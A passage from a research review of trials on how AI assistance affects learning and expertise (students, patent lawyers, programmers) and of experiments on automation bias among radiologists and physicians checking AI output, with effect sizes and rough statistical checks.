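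The second group had all the help the first group had, plus an option they were free to ignore. Someone who rations help well should never do worse for having such an option, so many of these players must have asked for help when they would have been better off thinking for themselves. They may have known this and given in to temptation, in which case they needed a limit on help, or they may have misjudged what they were learning, in which case they needed information. The result doesn't show that either kind of help beat practice without AI.

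One possible way to limit AI help is to deduct points for each request. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 124 adults solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order. For part of the session, some could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object. They earned a point for each puzzle solved and lost either 0.10 or 0.18 of a point for each request.

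People asked the AI for help 6.7 times at the lower price, compared with 3.3 times at the higher price. After the help was removed, all the groups were equally accurate, but the group offered the lower price took about 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 87 for the higher-price group and 92 for the group that had no AI. The lower-price group also improved least over the session on speed and accuracy combined. Most of these differences are weak, and the difference in requests passes only a lenient statistical test, but the results fit the idea that cheap help slows learning. About 40% of the people with access never asked for help, apparently because they were rationing it or liked solving puzzles.

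Limiting students' access to AI can also lower their scores. Fischer, Rau and Rilke gave 334 university students 25 minutes to study an economics text for a test, and paid them for correct answers. Some had an AI tutor throughout, some got it only after reading alone for ten minutes, and some had only the text. Overall, students with the tutor scored 0.23 SD higher than those without it. Those who had it from the start scored 0.21 SD higher than those who had to wait.

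Making students struggle first therefore led them to do worse, at least on a test the same day. One possible reason is that students gain nothing from ten minutes alone with a text they don't understand. The chess players, by contrast, were practising moves they could attempt, so a hint took away a chance to find the move themselves. That would explain both results, but it is only a guess, since the trials also differed in nearly everything else.

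### Who does the thinking

Many researchers reconcile these results by saying that AI helps when the student still does the thinking and harms when the AI does it. In Bastani's trial, the plain chatbot would do the pupils' thinking for them, but the tutor wouldn't. Contractor and Reyes's students mostly asked for explanations and did their own thinking. Some of the evidence supports this account.

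The best support comes from trials that gave every student the same AI and randomised how the researchers steered students' use of it. Contractor and Reyes found six such trials. In four, steering students towards working with the AI rather than handing work to it raised later test scores by between 0.13 and 0.78 SD. The methods included a tutor that withheld answers, a fixed sequence of prompts, written advice and a requirement to take notes. Fan adds a trial in which 968 people practised responding with empathy while an AI judged their attempts and coached them. They improved by 0.98 SD on most measures.

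The other evidence compares students by how they chose to use AI. Contractor and Reyes read their students' chat logs and identified those who had the AI do the work for them. These students' essays were 1.50 SD above the control group's when they used AI, but 0.14 SD below a week later without it. Students who had asked the AI for explanations kept most of their gain on the later test.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because only 9% of the AI users, six or seven people, were in the first category. They had also chosen to hand over the work, so they may have differed from the other students to begin with, like the answer-seekers in the persistence experiments. The same problem affects a study of Chinese secondary pupils, in which the harm from AI was concentrated among those who finished their homework fastest.

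*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of 6,000 Arizona pupils who had access to an AI maths tutor called Goblins. Those who solved at least two problems a week with it scored 0.11 SD higher at the end of the year than similar pupils who used it less. However, the pupils who used it more may have been keener, and might have scored higher even without the tutor.

Fan separates two things that the popular explanation runs together. One is the interface that researchers assign, such as a chatbot that gives only hints. The other is the share of the thinking that the student actually does. The supposed chain is

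interface → thinking the student does → later ability

Researchers have randomised which interface pupils use, but never how much pupils think while using it. A pupil given hints can click through them until the answer is obvious, and a pupil given a full solution can test every line of it. So when a tutor that gives hints improves exam scores, we know that the interface caused the improvement, but not that it did so by making pupils think more.

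As an invented example, suppose a hint-giving tutor raises the share of steps that pupils work out themselves from 30% to 60%, and raises exam scores by 0.18 SD. If the tutor works only through the extra thinking, then going from working out none of the steps to working out all of them would raise scores by 0.18 / 0.30, or 0.6 SD. But if half of the gain came from the tutor's more accurate information, as may have happened in Turkey, the same change would raise scores by only 0.3 SD. A company that made its chatbot withhold answers without making it more accurate would then get half the benefit it expected. The assumption that an intervention works through only one route also failed for the Maryland grades, where the offer of the assistant can't have worked only through its use.

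Several results also count against the explanation, or at least a simple version of it. In one of the six steering trials, by Franco and colleagues (2026), written guidance reduced how often students pasted questions into the AI, but their exam scores didn't improve. In another, a tutor that guided students produced no more knowledge than ordinary ChatGPT. In Lira's study, participants who looked at a finished letter learned as much as those who worked on one with the AI, and more than those who did all the work themselves.

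A semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues (2026) randomised the feedback that 329 students got from an AI. Some got direct advice on what to change, and others got only questions to make them reflect. Those who got direct advice had about three times the odds of revising their work. Students who got only questions often did nothing with them, so an interface that leaves the thinking to students may not get them to do it.

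A better test would measure the thinking and change it in several ways. Researchers could delay help for some students, charge others for it, and require others to write an attempt first, while recording how much each student worked out alone. If all three methods improved later ability in proportion to the extra thinking, the explanation would be much more credible. If the extra thinking greatly helped students who wrote an attempt first but did nothing for those whose help was delayed, the kind of thinking must matter more than the amount.

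### What desirable difficulties predicted

These trials support the central claim of the theory of desirable difficulties, that success during practice is a poor measure of learning. The pupils in Bastani's trial did better in practice and worse on the exam, and the students who handed their essays to ChatGPT lost their whole advantage in a week. The theory also gives a reason to expect Barcaui's result, and to expect that pupils will usually learn more from a tutor that makes them find the answer than from one that supplies it.

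The theory's predictions were less accurate where AI provided something to learn from. People who wrote their own letters did not learn more than people who watched a machine do it, and students who read alone before asking for help did no better than those who didn't, although a simple reading of the theory implies that both groups should have had an advantage. When Lira's team asked 150 people to predict the outcome, about two-thirds made the same mistake and expected solo practice to teach more than practice with AI.

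Defenders of the theory have two good replies. First, the difficulty may have been too great for these learners, in which case a worked example would help them more. Second, a test in the same session favours easy study. Fischer's students took their test straight after studying, and those who had to read alone might have been ahead a month later.

But replies like these can protect the theory from any result, because any difficulty that fails to help can be called undesirable afterwards. To be useful, the theory has to specify in advance which learners can overcome which difficulties. The advantage of effort should also grow over time, but there is little sign of that so far. Lira's AI group kept its lead after a day. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, the AI group lost about half of its lead in percentage points after a week, but the change could have been due to chance. Barcaui tested students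 only once, after 45 days. None of these trials tested the same students after a day, a month and a year, which is the evidence most needed to assess the theory.

### The missing test of error-finding

Students in these trials solved equations, answered multiple-choice questions or wrote essays. Almost none of the trials asked them to find a mistake. Solving and checking are different abilities, so lower scores on these tests may not show how much worse a student would be at checking an LLM's work.

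Lira's test comes closest to checking an LLM's work, because participants had to improve a badly written letter and so had to see what was wrong with it. But they knew that the letter was bad, and its faults were matters of style, such as long sentences and poor layout. Someone who checks an LLM's work usually gets a well-written page and doesn't know whether it contains a fault. Shen and Tamkin's trial did test debugging, but its participants were already professional programmers.

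The omission would be easy to fix. The 19-university trial used exam results from classes with nearly 4,800 students. If the researchers had added two finished solutions to each exam, one sound and one with a plausible error, and asked students which to trust and why, they could have measured whether the AI tools made students better or worse at checking. The sound solution is necessary because a student who distrusts everything would otherwise get full marks.

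## Trials with working professionals: what changes when expertise comes first

Most of the students in these trials knew little about the subject when they began. People who already know a subject sometimes learn more from a text that explains less. In *Are Good Texts Always Better?*, McNamara, Kintsch and colleagues (1996) gave junior high school pupils one of four versions of a text about heart disease. The fullest version spelled out how each sentence and paragraph related to the rest, while the barest left readers to work this out. Pupils who knew little about the subject did better with the fuller text. Pupils who knew more did better with the barest one on questions that required inference or problem solving, though not on questions about what the text had said. Apparently the gaps made these pupils use what they already knew, while the others knew too little to fill them.

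*The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres and colleagues, 2003) collects similar results about teaching methods. In one experiment, trade apprentices studied how to program industrial controllers. At first they learned more from worked examples than from solving problems, but after further training they learned more from solving problems.

The usual explanation is that experts have stored many patterns and compare new material with them as they read. In a 1973 chess study by Chase and Simon, a master who looked at a position from a real game for five seconds could put about 16 pieces back in the right places, and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master lost nearly all of that advantage because he knew no matching patterns. A lawyer who has read hundreds of patents can likewise notice a missing clause because she expects it. But stored patterns can also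 make explanations a burden, because reconciling an explanation with what she already knows takes an expert effort and teaches her little.

This leads to two predictions about professionals who use LLMs. If the model's output works like a lesson, experts should learn less from it than novices. If it works more like McNamara's barest text, which readers had to question and complete for themselves, experts should learn more. We can't tell in advance from the expertise reversal effect which comparison is right.

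### Three months in patent law

*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 US firms for three months. A patent application describes an invention and makes claims, the sentences that define what the patent protects. The researchers randomly chose 90 of the lawyers to receive an AI writing assistant, and the other 43 kept using their usual legal software.

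The Korean summary *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026) describes the assistant and the tests. InFlow, an unreleased Google tool, could rewrite a passage on request, insert new text, comment on a draft as an editor or specialist might, and look for inconsistencies. The lawyers wrote two drafts, each from an inventor's notes and drawings for a made-up invention. On the second occasion they also corrected a draft full of errors, and nobody could use AI for that task.

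| Task | Timing | AI allowed | Lawyers who finished (AI group, control group) | AI group compared with control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a draft | About day 10 | AI group only | 70, 35 | +0.34 SD |
| Write a harder draft | About day 90 | AI group only | 67, 31 | +0.38 SD |
| Correct a faulty draft | About day 90 | Nobody | 62, 29 | Seniors +0.45 SD; juniors no average gain |

Without knowing who had used AI, two lawyers from a separate firm graded each piece of work for accuracy, completeness, clarity, enforceability in court, and whether the claims were as broad as the rules allow.

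Autor and colleagues counted lawyers with at least seven years' experience as senior. The assistant improved juniors' drafts more than seniors'. But when everyone had to correct a draft alone, juniors who had used AI for three months did no better on average than juniors who hadn't. Their scores also varied more, and Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?* describes a split into more strong scores and more low ones. The average senior who had used AI outscored about 67% of the seniors who hadn't. In *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Autor called AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer".

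The lawyers corrected a draft only at the end, so "gain" here means a lead over the control group. The trial did not measure how much any individual lawyer improved, and it can't show whether juniors in both groups got better at reviewing over the three months.

### Correcting a draft as a test of oversight

Of the tests in these trials, correcting the faulty draft comes closest to measuring unaided checking skill. The AI-written draft contained both serious errors and errors of style. The lawyers had to find the faults, fix them, and write five to ten comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses. Only a trained reader would recognise some of the faults. Patent lawyers use the phrase "patent profanity" for words such as "must" and "essential", which look harmless but can narrow what a patent protects. A reviewer who relied on fluency would miss errors of substance. Nordqvist (2026), in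 *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, points out that a polished sentence can still get the technology wrong or protect something other than what the inventor intended.

The task still differs from everyday oversight. The lawyers could see that they were taking a test and were paid their normal hourly rate, so they had time and a reason to look carefully. An engineer who has to approve twelve changes before lunch has less of both. The task also included no sound draft, so the AI group may simply have become more willing to make changes. The graders rated the work on general qualities, so a lawyer could in principle score well by rewriting the draft elegantly while missing a fatal claim. Counting the planted errors found and missed would have been more informative.

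The seniors may also have been practising for this task. Anyone who uses an AI writing assistant for three months reads a lot of AI text and decides what to keep. According to the principle of transfer-appropriate processing, that should be good preparation for correcting an AI-written draft. If so, the seniors improved specifically at checking AI work and might show no gain on a draft by a human trainee. That would be a good result for oversight of AI, but weaker evidence that AI deepens legal expertise in general.

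### What 91 lawyers can show

Only 91 of the 133 lawyers finished the review task. Dropout was about equal in the two groups, 31% with AI and 33% without, so uneven dropout is less of a worry than in Liu and colleagues' first experiment on persistence. The small number of juniors is a bigger problem. According to Park, 24 juniors did the review task, only seven of them in the control group.

A rough calculation shows how little seven people can establish. If scores in each group have a spread of 1 SD, the standard error of the difference between two groups of n₁ and n₂ people is about

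√(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

With 17 juniors using AI and 7 working without it, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 SD. The 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so an observed average gain of zero is compatible with a true effect anywhere between −0.9 and +0.9 SD. That range includes a gain as large as the seniors' and a loss of the same size.

For the 45 seniors with AI and the 22 without, the standard error is 0.26 SD, and the interval around their gain of 0.45 SD runs from just below zero to almost 1. This is only a crude check, because adjusting for differences between firms or graders could narrow these ranges.

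The main claim, though, is that seniors gained more than juniors, and that comparison combines the uncertainty in both groups' effects. If the juniors' effect was exactly zero, the difference between the groups is 0.45 SD, with an interval from about −0.6 to +1.5. The evidence that seniors gained is therefore better than the evidence that they gained more than juniors did. The wider spread of juniors' scores is also uncertain. With seven people in the comparison group, the true spread in that group could be anything from about two-thirds to more than twice the observed spread.

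The graders agreed only moderately, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.59. Such disagreement adds noise, which makes a real effect harder to detect but wouldn't by itself create one.

Lichtenberg reports that Google, which supplied the tool, also conducted the study and paid its direct costs, that all six of Autor's co-authors work there, and that the participating firms do patent work for the company. Outsiders did the grading blind, which limits how far these ties could have distorted the scores. The comparison by experience was also planned, since Autor had registered the trial, as *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, to study lawyers "at various levels of expertise". And a company looking for good publicity would be unlikely to announce that its tool does nothing for junior lawyers. Given Google's role, the seniors' gain deserves the most caution, and another team should try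 to repeat it with a different tool.

The trial ran from May 2025 to February 2026, so the tool is from an earlier generation. Current and former in-house lawyers from Google and Meta have since said that experienced attorneys often prefer AI-drafted patents to human ones in blind tests, according to Law360's *Tech In-House Attys Say AI Rivals Humans At Writing Patents*. Better drafts give juniors better examples to learn from, but leave seniors with fewer errors to practise on. It's hard to say which effect would matter more.

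### Experienced programmers as beginners

The patent lawyers worked in their own field, whereas *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied experienced programmers on an unfamiliar task. The 52 participants wrote Python at least once a week but had never used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years.

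The programmers had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that kept counting while other functions ran, and then a function that retrieved records and handled missing ones. Half could use a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which had access to their code and could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors in code, explain what code did, and answer questions about how the library works.

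The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the control group 67%, according to Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The difference is 17 percentage points, which makes the AI group's score about a quarter lower, not 17% lower as people often say. The effect was 0.74 standard deviations, larger than most of those in the student trials. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. The control group knew more about the library afterwards, even though four of its 26 members didn't finish the second task and everyone with AI did.

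The gap was largest on the debugging questions and smallest on the code-reading ones. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned this comparison, but the result makes sense. Both groups had read plenty of Trio code during the tasks, but the control group had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, so they had practised debugging and the AI group mostly hadn't. This matters for oversight because debugging is the part of the quiz most like checking an LLM's work.

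AI users seemed partly aware of what they had missed. They found the tasks easier than the control group did, but the control group reported learning more and did learn more. The developers in METR's trial, by contrast, thought AI had saved them time, although it had slowed them down.

The control group scored higher at every level of experience, though only four participants had been coding for less than four years. Long experience with Python didn't prevent this gap because, in Fan's terms, the participants' ability with Trio was still forming.

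Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users by how they had worked.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors again and again | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
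| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 86% comes from only two people. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom three about 69%, roughly the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the assistant, as they did in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and those who wanted to understand Trio would probably have learned more under any conditions. The averages therefore don't show that AI does no harm to people who ask for explanations.

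The two people in the last row of the table started as the four in the first row did, by having the AI write the code, but then asked about that code. If the pattern holds up in a larger trial, what learners do after getting an answer may matter as much as whether they ask for it. Lira's participants learned from reading finished letters, which is consistent with this.

Shen and Tamkin paid participants a flat $150 and told them to finish as fast as they could, which encouraged them to hand the work to the AI. An engineer who will have to maintain the code for years has more reason to understand it. But coding tools that act without waiting for questions leave the user even less to do, and Shen and Tamkin expect them to cause a larger loss in learning. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and immediate tests usually favour easy study, so a later quiz would probably not have helped the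 AI group.

Keeping control groups from using AI was difficult. In an early pilot, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and explicit warnings in a second pilot only reduced this to about 25%. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem with screen recordings. Some of the patent lawyers in Autor's control group may also have used a chatbot during the three months. If they did, the measured effects of AI are probably smaller than the true ones.

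### Explaining the gap between seniors and juniors

Chance could account for the whole difference between senior and junior lawyers, because the control group had only seven juniors. If the difference is real, Autor's explanation is that only lawyers with "foundational mental models" could use the assistant to improve. For example, the assistant might suggest two changes to a claim, one that broadens the protection and another that subtly narrows it. A senior who can tell which is which learns a new phrasing from the first and practices spotting a fault with the second. A junior who can't tell them apart may adopt both, which Greengrass calls mis-skilling. This could also explain why the juniors' scores spread out, if some knew just enough to judge the suggestions and others didn't.

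The results for programmers fit this explanation, because people with seven years' experience did worse with AI when the material was new to them. The experiments on illusory truth fit it too, because rating a statement's accuracy protected only people who knew the relevant facts. But the patent trial recorded years in practice, a rough stand-in for knowledge. The two trials also differed in much more than familiarity. The lawyers' trial lasted three months and involved improving a skill they already had, while the programmers had about an hour to start on a new one.

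Seniors may instead have used the tool differently. A junior under pressure to produce might accept whole paragraphs from it, while a senior might use it to test her own draft. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with AI advice that was almost always wrong. When the advice appeared automatically, the rate at which people suspended judgement fell from 35% to 1%. Paying people for accuracy made them more careful and more accurate. The experimenters concluded that AI changes people's willingness to use their judgement, not their capacity for it. But pay helped people both with and without AI, and didn't shrink the effect of having AI. If AI only reduced willingness, one would expect pay to close some of the gap.

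Even so, deferring less would give a lawyer more practice. *The Capability Transfer* also notes that when advice is usually right, it's rational to follow it each time, but doing so removes the practice that builds expertise. A junior lawyer whose assistant writes better claims than he does is in this position. How a lawyer uses the assistant is hard to separate from what he knows, though, because he has to know a good deal about claims to ask a sharp question about one.

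The test may also have favoured seniors, because correcting other people's drafts is a large part of a senior patent lawyer's job, while juniors spend more of their time writing. Three months with an AI that writes well might have improved the juniors' own writing, as it did for Lira's participants. We don't know, because nobody asked the lawyers to write a draft without AI afterwards.

Selection may also explain some of the difference between seniors and juniors, because the researchers could randomise who got the assistant but not who had seven years' experience. People who are slow to learn patent law, or who dislike it, often leave before then. The seniors may therefore have been faster learners than the average junior, and might have gained from the tool even in their first year. The firms also nominated the participants, and may have chosen seniors and juniors for different reasons.

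A trial with law students suggests that inexperience doesn't rule out learning with AI. Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz, of the University of Minnesota, gave about 100 second- and third-year students four legal tasks, one after another. According to Midwest Frontier AI, some students could use Gemini 2.5 Pro from the start, while others could use it only for final editing. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the students who used AI early did better later on, even after they lost access to it. They may have understood the legal materials better because the AI helped them through the first task, without becoming better lawyers. Still, their gains suggest that not every beginner needs a senior's mental models to benefit from AI.

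What lawyers know and how they use the assistant probably both contribute to the gap, since each makes the other easier. To separate them, researchers could randomise how lawyers use the assistant as well as whether they have it. Some would write their own claim before seeing the AI's version, and others would start from the AI's draft. If use explains why seniors gain more, juniors who write first should gain about as much as seniors. Each lawyer would also correct two faulty drafts, one in a technology they know and one in a technology they don't. If stored knowledge explains the gap, seniors should keep their gain on the familiar draft and lose most of it on the unfamiliar one, whereas a fast learner should do fairly well on both.

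Such a trial would have to be much larger. By the same rough calculation as before, an 80% chance of detecting a 0.45 SD difference between seniors' and juniors' gains requires about 155 people in each of four groups: seniors and juniors, with and without AI. That means about 620 lawyers completing the trial, nearly seven times as many as Autor and colleagues had. Varying how people use the assistant would require even more.

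## Experiments on people checking machine output

Unlike the patent lawyers who corrected a faulty draft, people who check machine output usually have other work to do and an aid that is nearly always right. Under those conditions, even experts can miss errors they would have found without the aid.

Automation bias can lead people to miss a problem the aid missed (omission) or to follow its bad advice (commission). Omission errors may be harder to avoid because nothing draws the person's attention to the problem. If a program that comments on pull requests wrongly flags a safe line, the engineer can examine that claim, but if it overlooks a security hole, she has no comment to check.

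Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, traces both complacency and automation bias largely to attention. People monitor an automated task less well when manual tasks compete for their attention, and simple practice does not fix this. The review also found automation bias in teams, so a second person checking the output will not necessarily catch what the first one missed. These conclusions predate LLMs, but newer experiments in medicine are mostly consistent with them.

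### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious it looks. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

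| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group averaged more than 15 years of practice, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*. Their accuracy was 37 percentage points lower when the suggestion was wrong, a little under two-thirds of the 60-point drop in the inexperienced group.

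When the suggestions were right, the three groups were within three points of each other. A hospital whose AI is nearly always right would see little difference between novices and veterans, so it could easily conclude that it doesn't need the veterans.

The size of these drops is a poor guide to ordinary practice. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the AI was simulated, and an aid that is wrong on 12 of 40 cases is worse than most hospitals would accept. The experiment also compared wrong suggestions with right ones, not with unaided reading. If right suggestions raised accuracy above the unaided level, that accounts for part of the gap, and the wrong suggestions did less harm than the full drop implies.

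In some studies, experience seems to have protected readers completely from the AI's mistakes. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each of these figures comes from 30 readings.

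*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found a similar pattern among radiology residents. Misleading estimates nearly halved early-stage residents' diagnostic accuracy on malignant cases, while the accuracy of residents who had completed a breast imaging rotation changed little. This suggests a few months of relevant training may matter more than total years in the profession.

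### When the AI misses a cancer

Experts may find it easier to dismiss a false alarm than to notice what an aid has missed. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, describes an experiment in which ten readers from the English breast screening programme read mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the cases first unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas.

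The test set had 14 cancers that the tool missed. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the median reader caught 71% of them unaided and 39% with the tool. The comparison is with unaided reading, so the drop can't be due to losing good advice. The unaided reading always came first, which is a weakness, but having seen the cases before should have made the second reading easier.

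False alarms did not cause the same harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases that the tool had marked, compared with 21% when they read the same cases unaided. On one healthy mammogram, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without the tool, but only two did with it. The tool had marked three areas on that mammogram, but it gave them suspicion scores of at most 35 out of 100, which may have reassured the readers.

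Readers looked slightly less carefully at the cancers the tool had missed. They made 0.44 fixations per second, down from 0.47, and each lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These changes seem too small to explain why detection fell by almost half. Some readers probably looked straight at a cancer and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

Looking where the AI points is often a good strategy. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and detected cancer more accurately overall. But this habit also makes them more likely to miss a cancer when the AI misses it. In the test set Taib's team used, the tool had missed 14 of 40 cancers, so the 32-point drop applies to the tool's misses, not to screening as a whole.

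### Physicians with faulty diagnoses from an LLM

An LLM's diagnosis comes with reasons, which gives a physician more to check than a mark on an image. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

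Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed set scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 20. All the physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but it did not fully protect them from the effect of flawed recommendations.

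The effect of a single bad recommendation was probably larger than 14 points, because that figure averages over all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the errors affected only those participants, they lost around 40 points (28 / 0.70) on each case with an error.

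As in Dratsch's experiment, though, the comparison group received correct advice. The trial shows that physicians failed to filter out the errors, but not how they would have performed without an LLM.

### When adding a person lowers quality

Whether a company should add a reviewer depends partly on how well the AI does alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 SD better than people alone, but 0.23 SD worse (95% interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of the two was better alone.

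The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 SD, but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 SD. In one experiment, people and an AI classified photographs of birds and looked for fake hotel reviews, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each task.

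| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. A little algebra shows why this matters so much. Let a be the share of the AI's outputs that are right, c the chance that the reviewer corrects a wrong one, and s the chance that she spoils a right one. The reviewer changes accuracy by

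(1 − a)c − as

The first term measures the errors she fixes, and the second measures the correct outputs she spoils. As the AI improves, she has fewer errors to fix and more correct outputs to spoil. If she corrects half of the AI's errors and the AI is right 73% of the time, she improves the result as long as she spoils fewer than about 18% of its correct outputs. If the AI is right 97% of the time and she still corrects half of its errors, the limit is about 1.5%.

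In over 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. However, the formula counts all errors equally, and a reviewer who spoils many trivial outputs but stops one fatal prescription may be well worth having. Reviewers can also send work back instead of changing it themselves, so when the engineer objects to a sound change, she usually wastes an hour of a colleague's time but does not introduce a bug.

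These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and mostly involved older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled experiments on generative AI and found much the same result. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 SD, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35 SD (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52). Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a score for the AI working alone, so the second figure is based on a small part of the research.

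For *AutoAnalysis*, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Its results agree with the earlier analysis, which covered almost entirely different studies, so a serious extraction error is less likely. Results still varied greatly between experiments, so neither average reliably predicts what will happen in a particular workplace. As models improve, the AI will be better alone at more tasks, and giving a person the final say on such tasks tends to lower accuracy.

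People can lower quality by failing to benefit from good advice, as well as by trusting bad advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 physicians access to an LLM. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, physicians with access had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without, while the LLM alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

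A reviewer who adds nothing can also do harm by making a system look safer than it is. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by researchers who study oversight, finds limited evidence that a human check reduces the risks of AI, but strong evidence that it makes people more willing to accept AI. For example, patients may trust an AI diagnosis more because a doctor approved it, even if the doctor would have approved it whether or not it was right.

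### Making people decide first, or wait

If people follow AI advice because it is easier than thinking the problem through, making them think first might help. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three "cognitive forcing functions" meant to do this. One made people choose an answer before they saw the AI's, another made them wait for the AI's answer, and a third showed it only if they asked. People who used these procedures followed wrong recommendations less often than people who were simply shown a recommendation with an explanation.

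Participants also tended to dislike the procedures that helped them most. The procedures mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, who are perhaps already the least likely to accept an answer without examining it. In the formula above, the procedures raised c, the share of errors that people correct. The procedures improve the overall result only if people don't also start to reject good advice.

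A recent trial suggests that deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes little difference when the AI is good. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues assigned 70 US physicians either to see a customised GPT-4's diagnosis before giving their own or to give their own first. In both groups, the system then summarised where the two diagnoses agreed and differed, and physicians could revise their answers.

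| | AI first | Physician first |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Physicians who enjoyed using the tool | 96% | 98% |
| Cases where the AI listed all three of the physician's initial diagnoses | 3% | 48% |

The physicians who answered first had averaged 75% before they saw the AI's answer, so the advice helped them. But the difference in overall score between answering first and seeing the AI's answer first could easily be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to patients, physicians who saw the AI's answer first scored about 9 points higher. This is only weak evidence that answering first is harmful, since the 95% interval runs from 1 to 16 points and this was one of several comparisons.

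The trial also does not show that deciding first is useless as a safeguard. The AI alone averaged 87%, and the researchers planted no errors, so physicians had few chances to benefit from their own judgement. A fair test of the procedure would need cases where the AI is wrong.

Physicians who answered first took 92 seconds longer per case, a modest increase of about 15%. This excludes six physicians who hadn't followed instructions, all of them in the group that had to answer first. Some of the six had pasted in the case without giving an answer of their own. If a company introduces the same rule, some of its reviewers will probably skip that step too.

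The last row of the table shows that when physicians answered first and the AI could see their answer, its own list matched theirs far more often. Everett and colleagues call this anchoring by the AI. A physician who takes such agreement as independent confirmation is partly hearing her own opinion repeated. In principle, this can be fixed by having the AI give its answer before it receives hers.

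Even then, deciding first doesn't make the physician check the AI's reasoning. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that people who decide first still have to make sense of the AI's finished answer, and may be anchored on their own answer. They describe alternatives such as a system that only asks questions about the person's analysis, or one that gives evidence for and against each option without recommending any. Their argument is conceptual and includes no new experiment.

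### Telling people where to look

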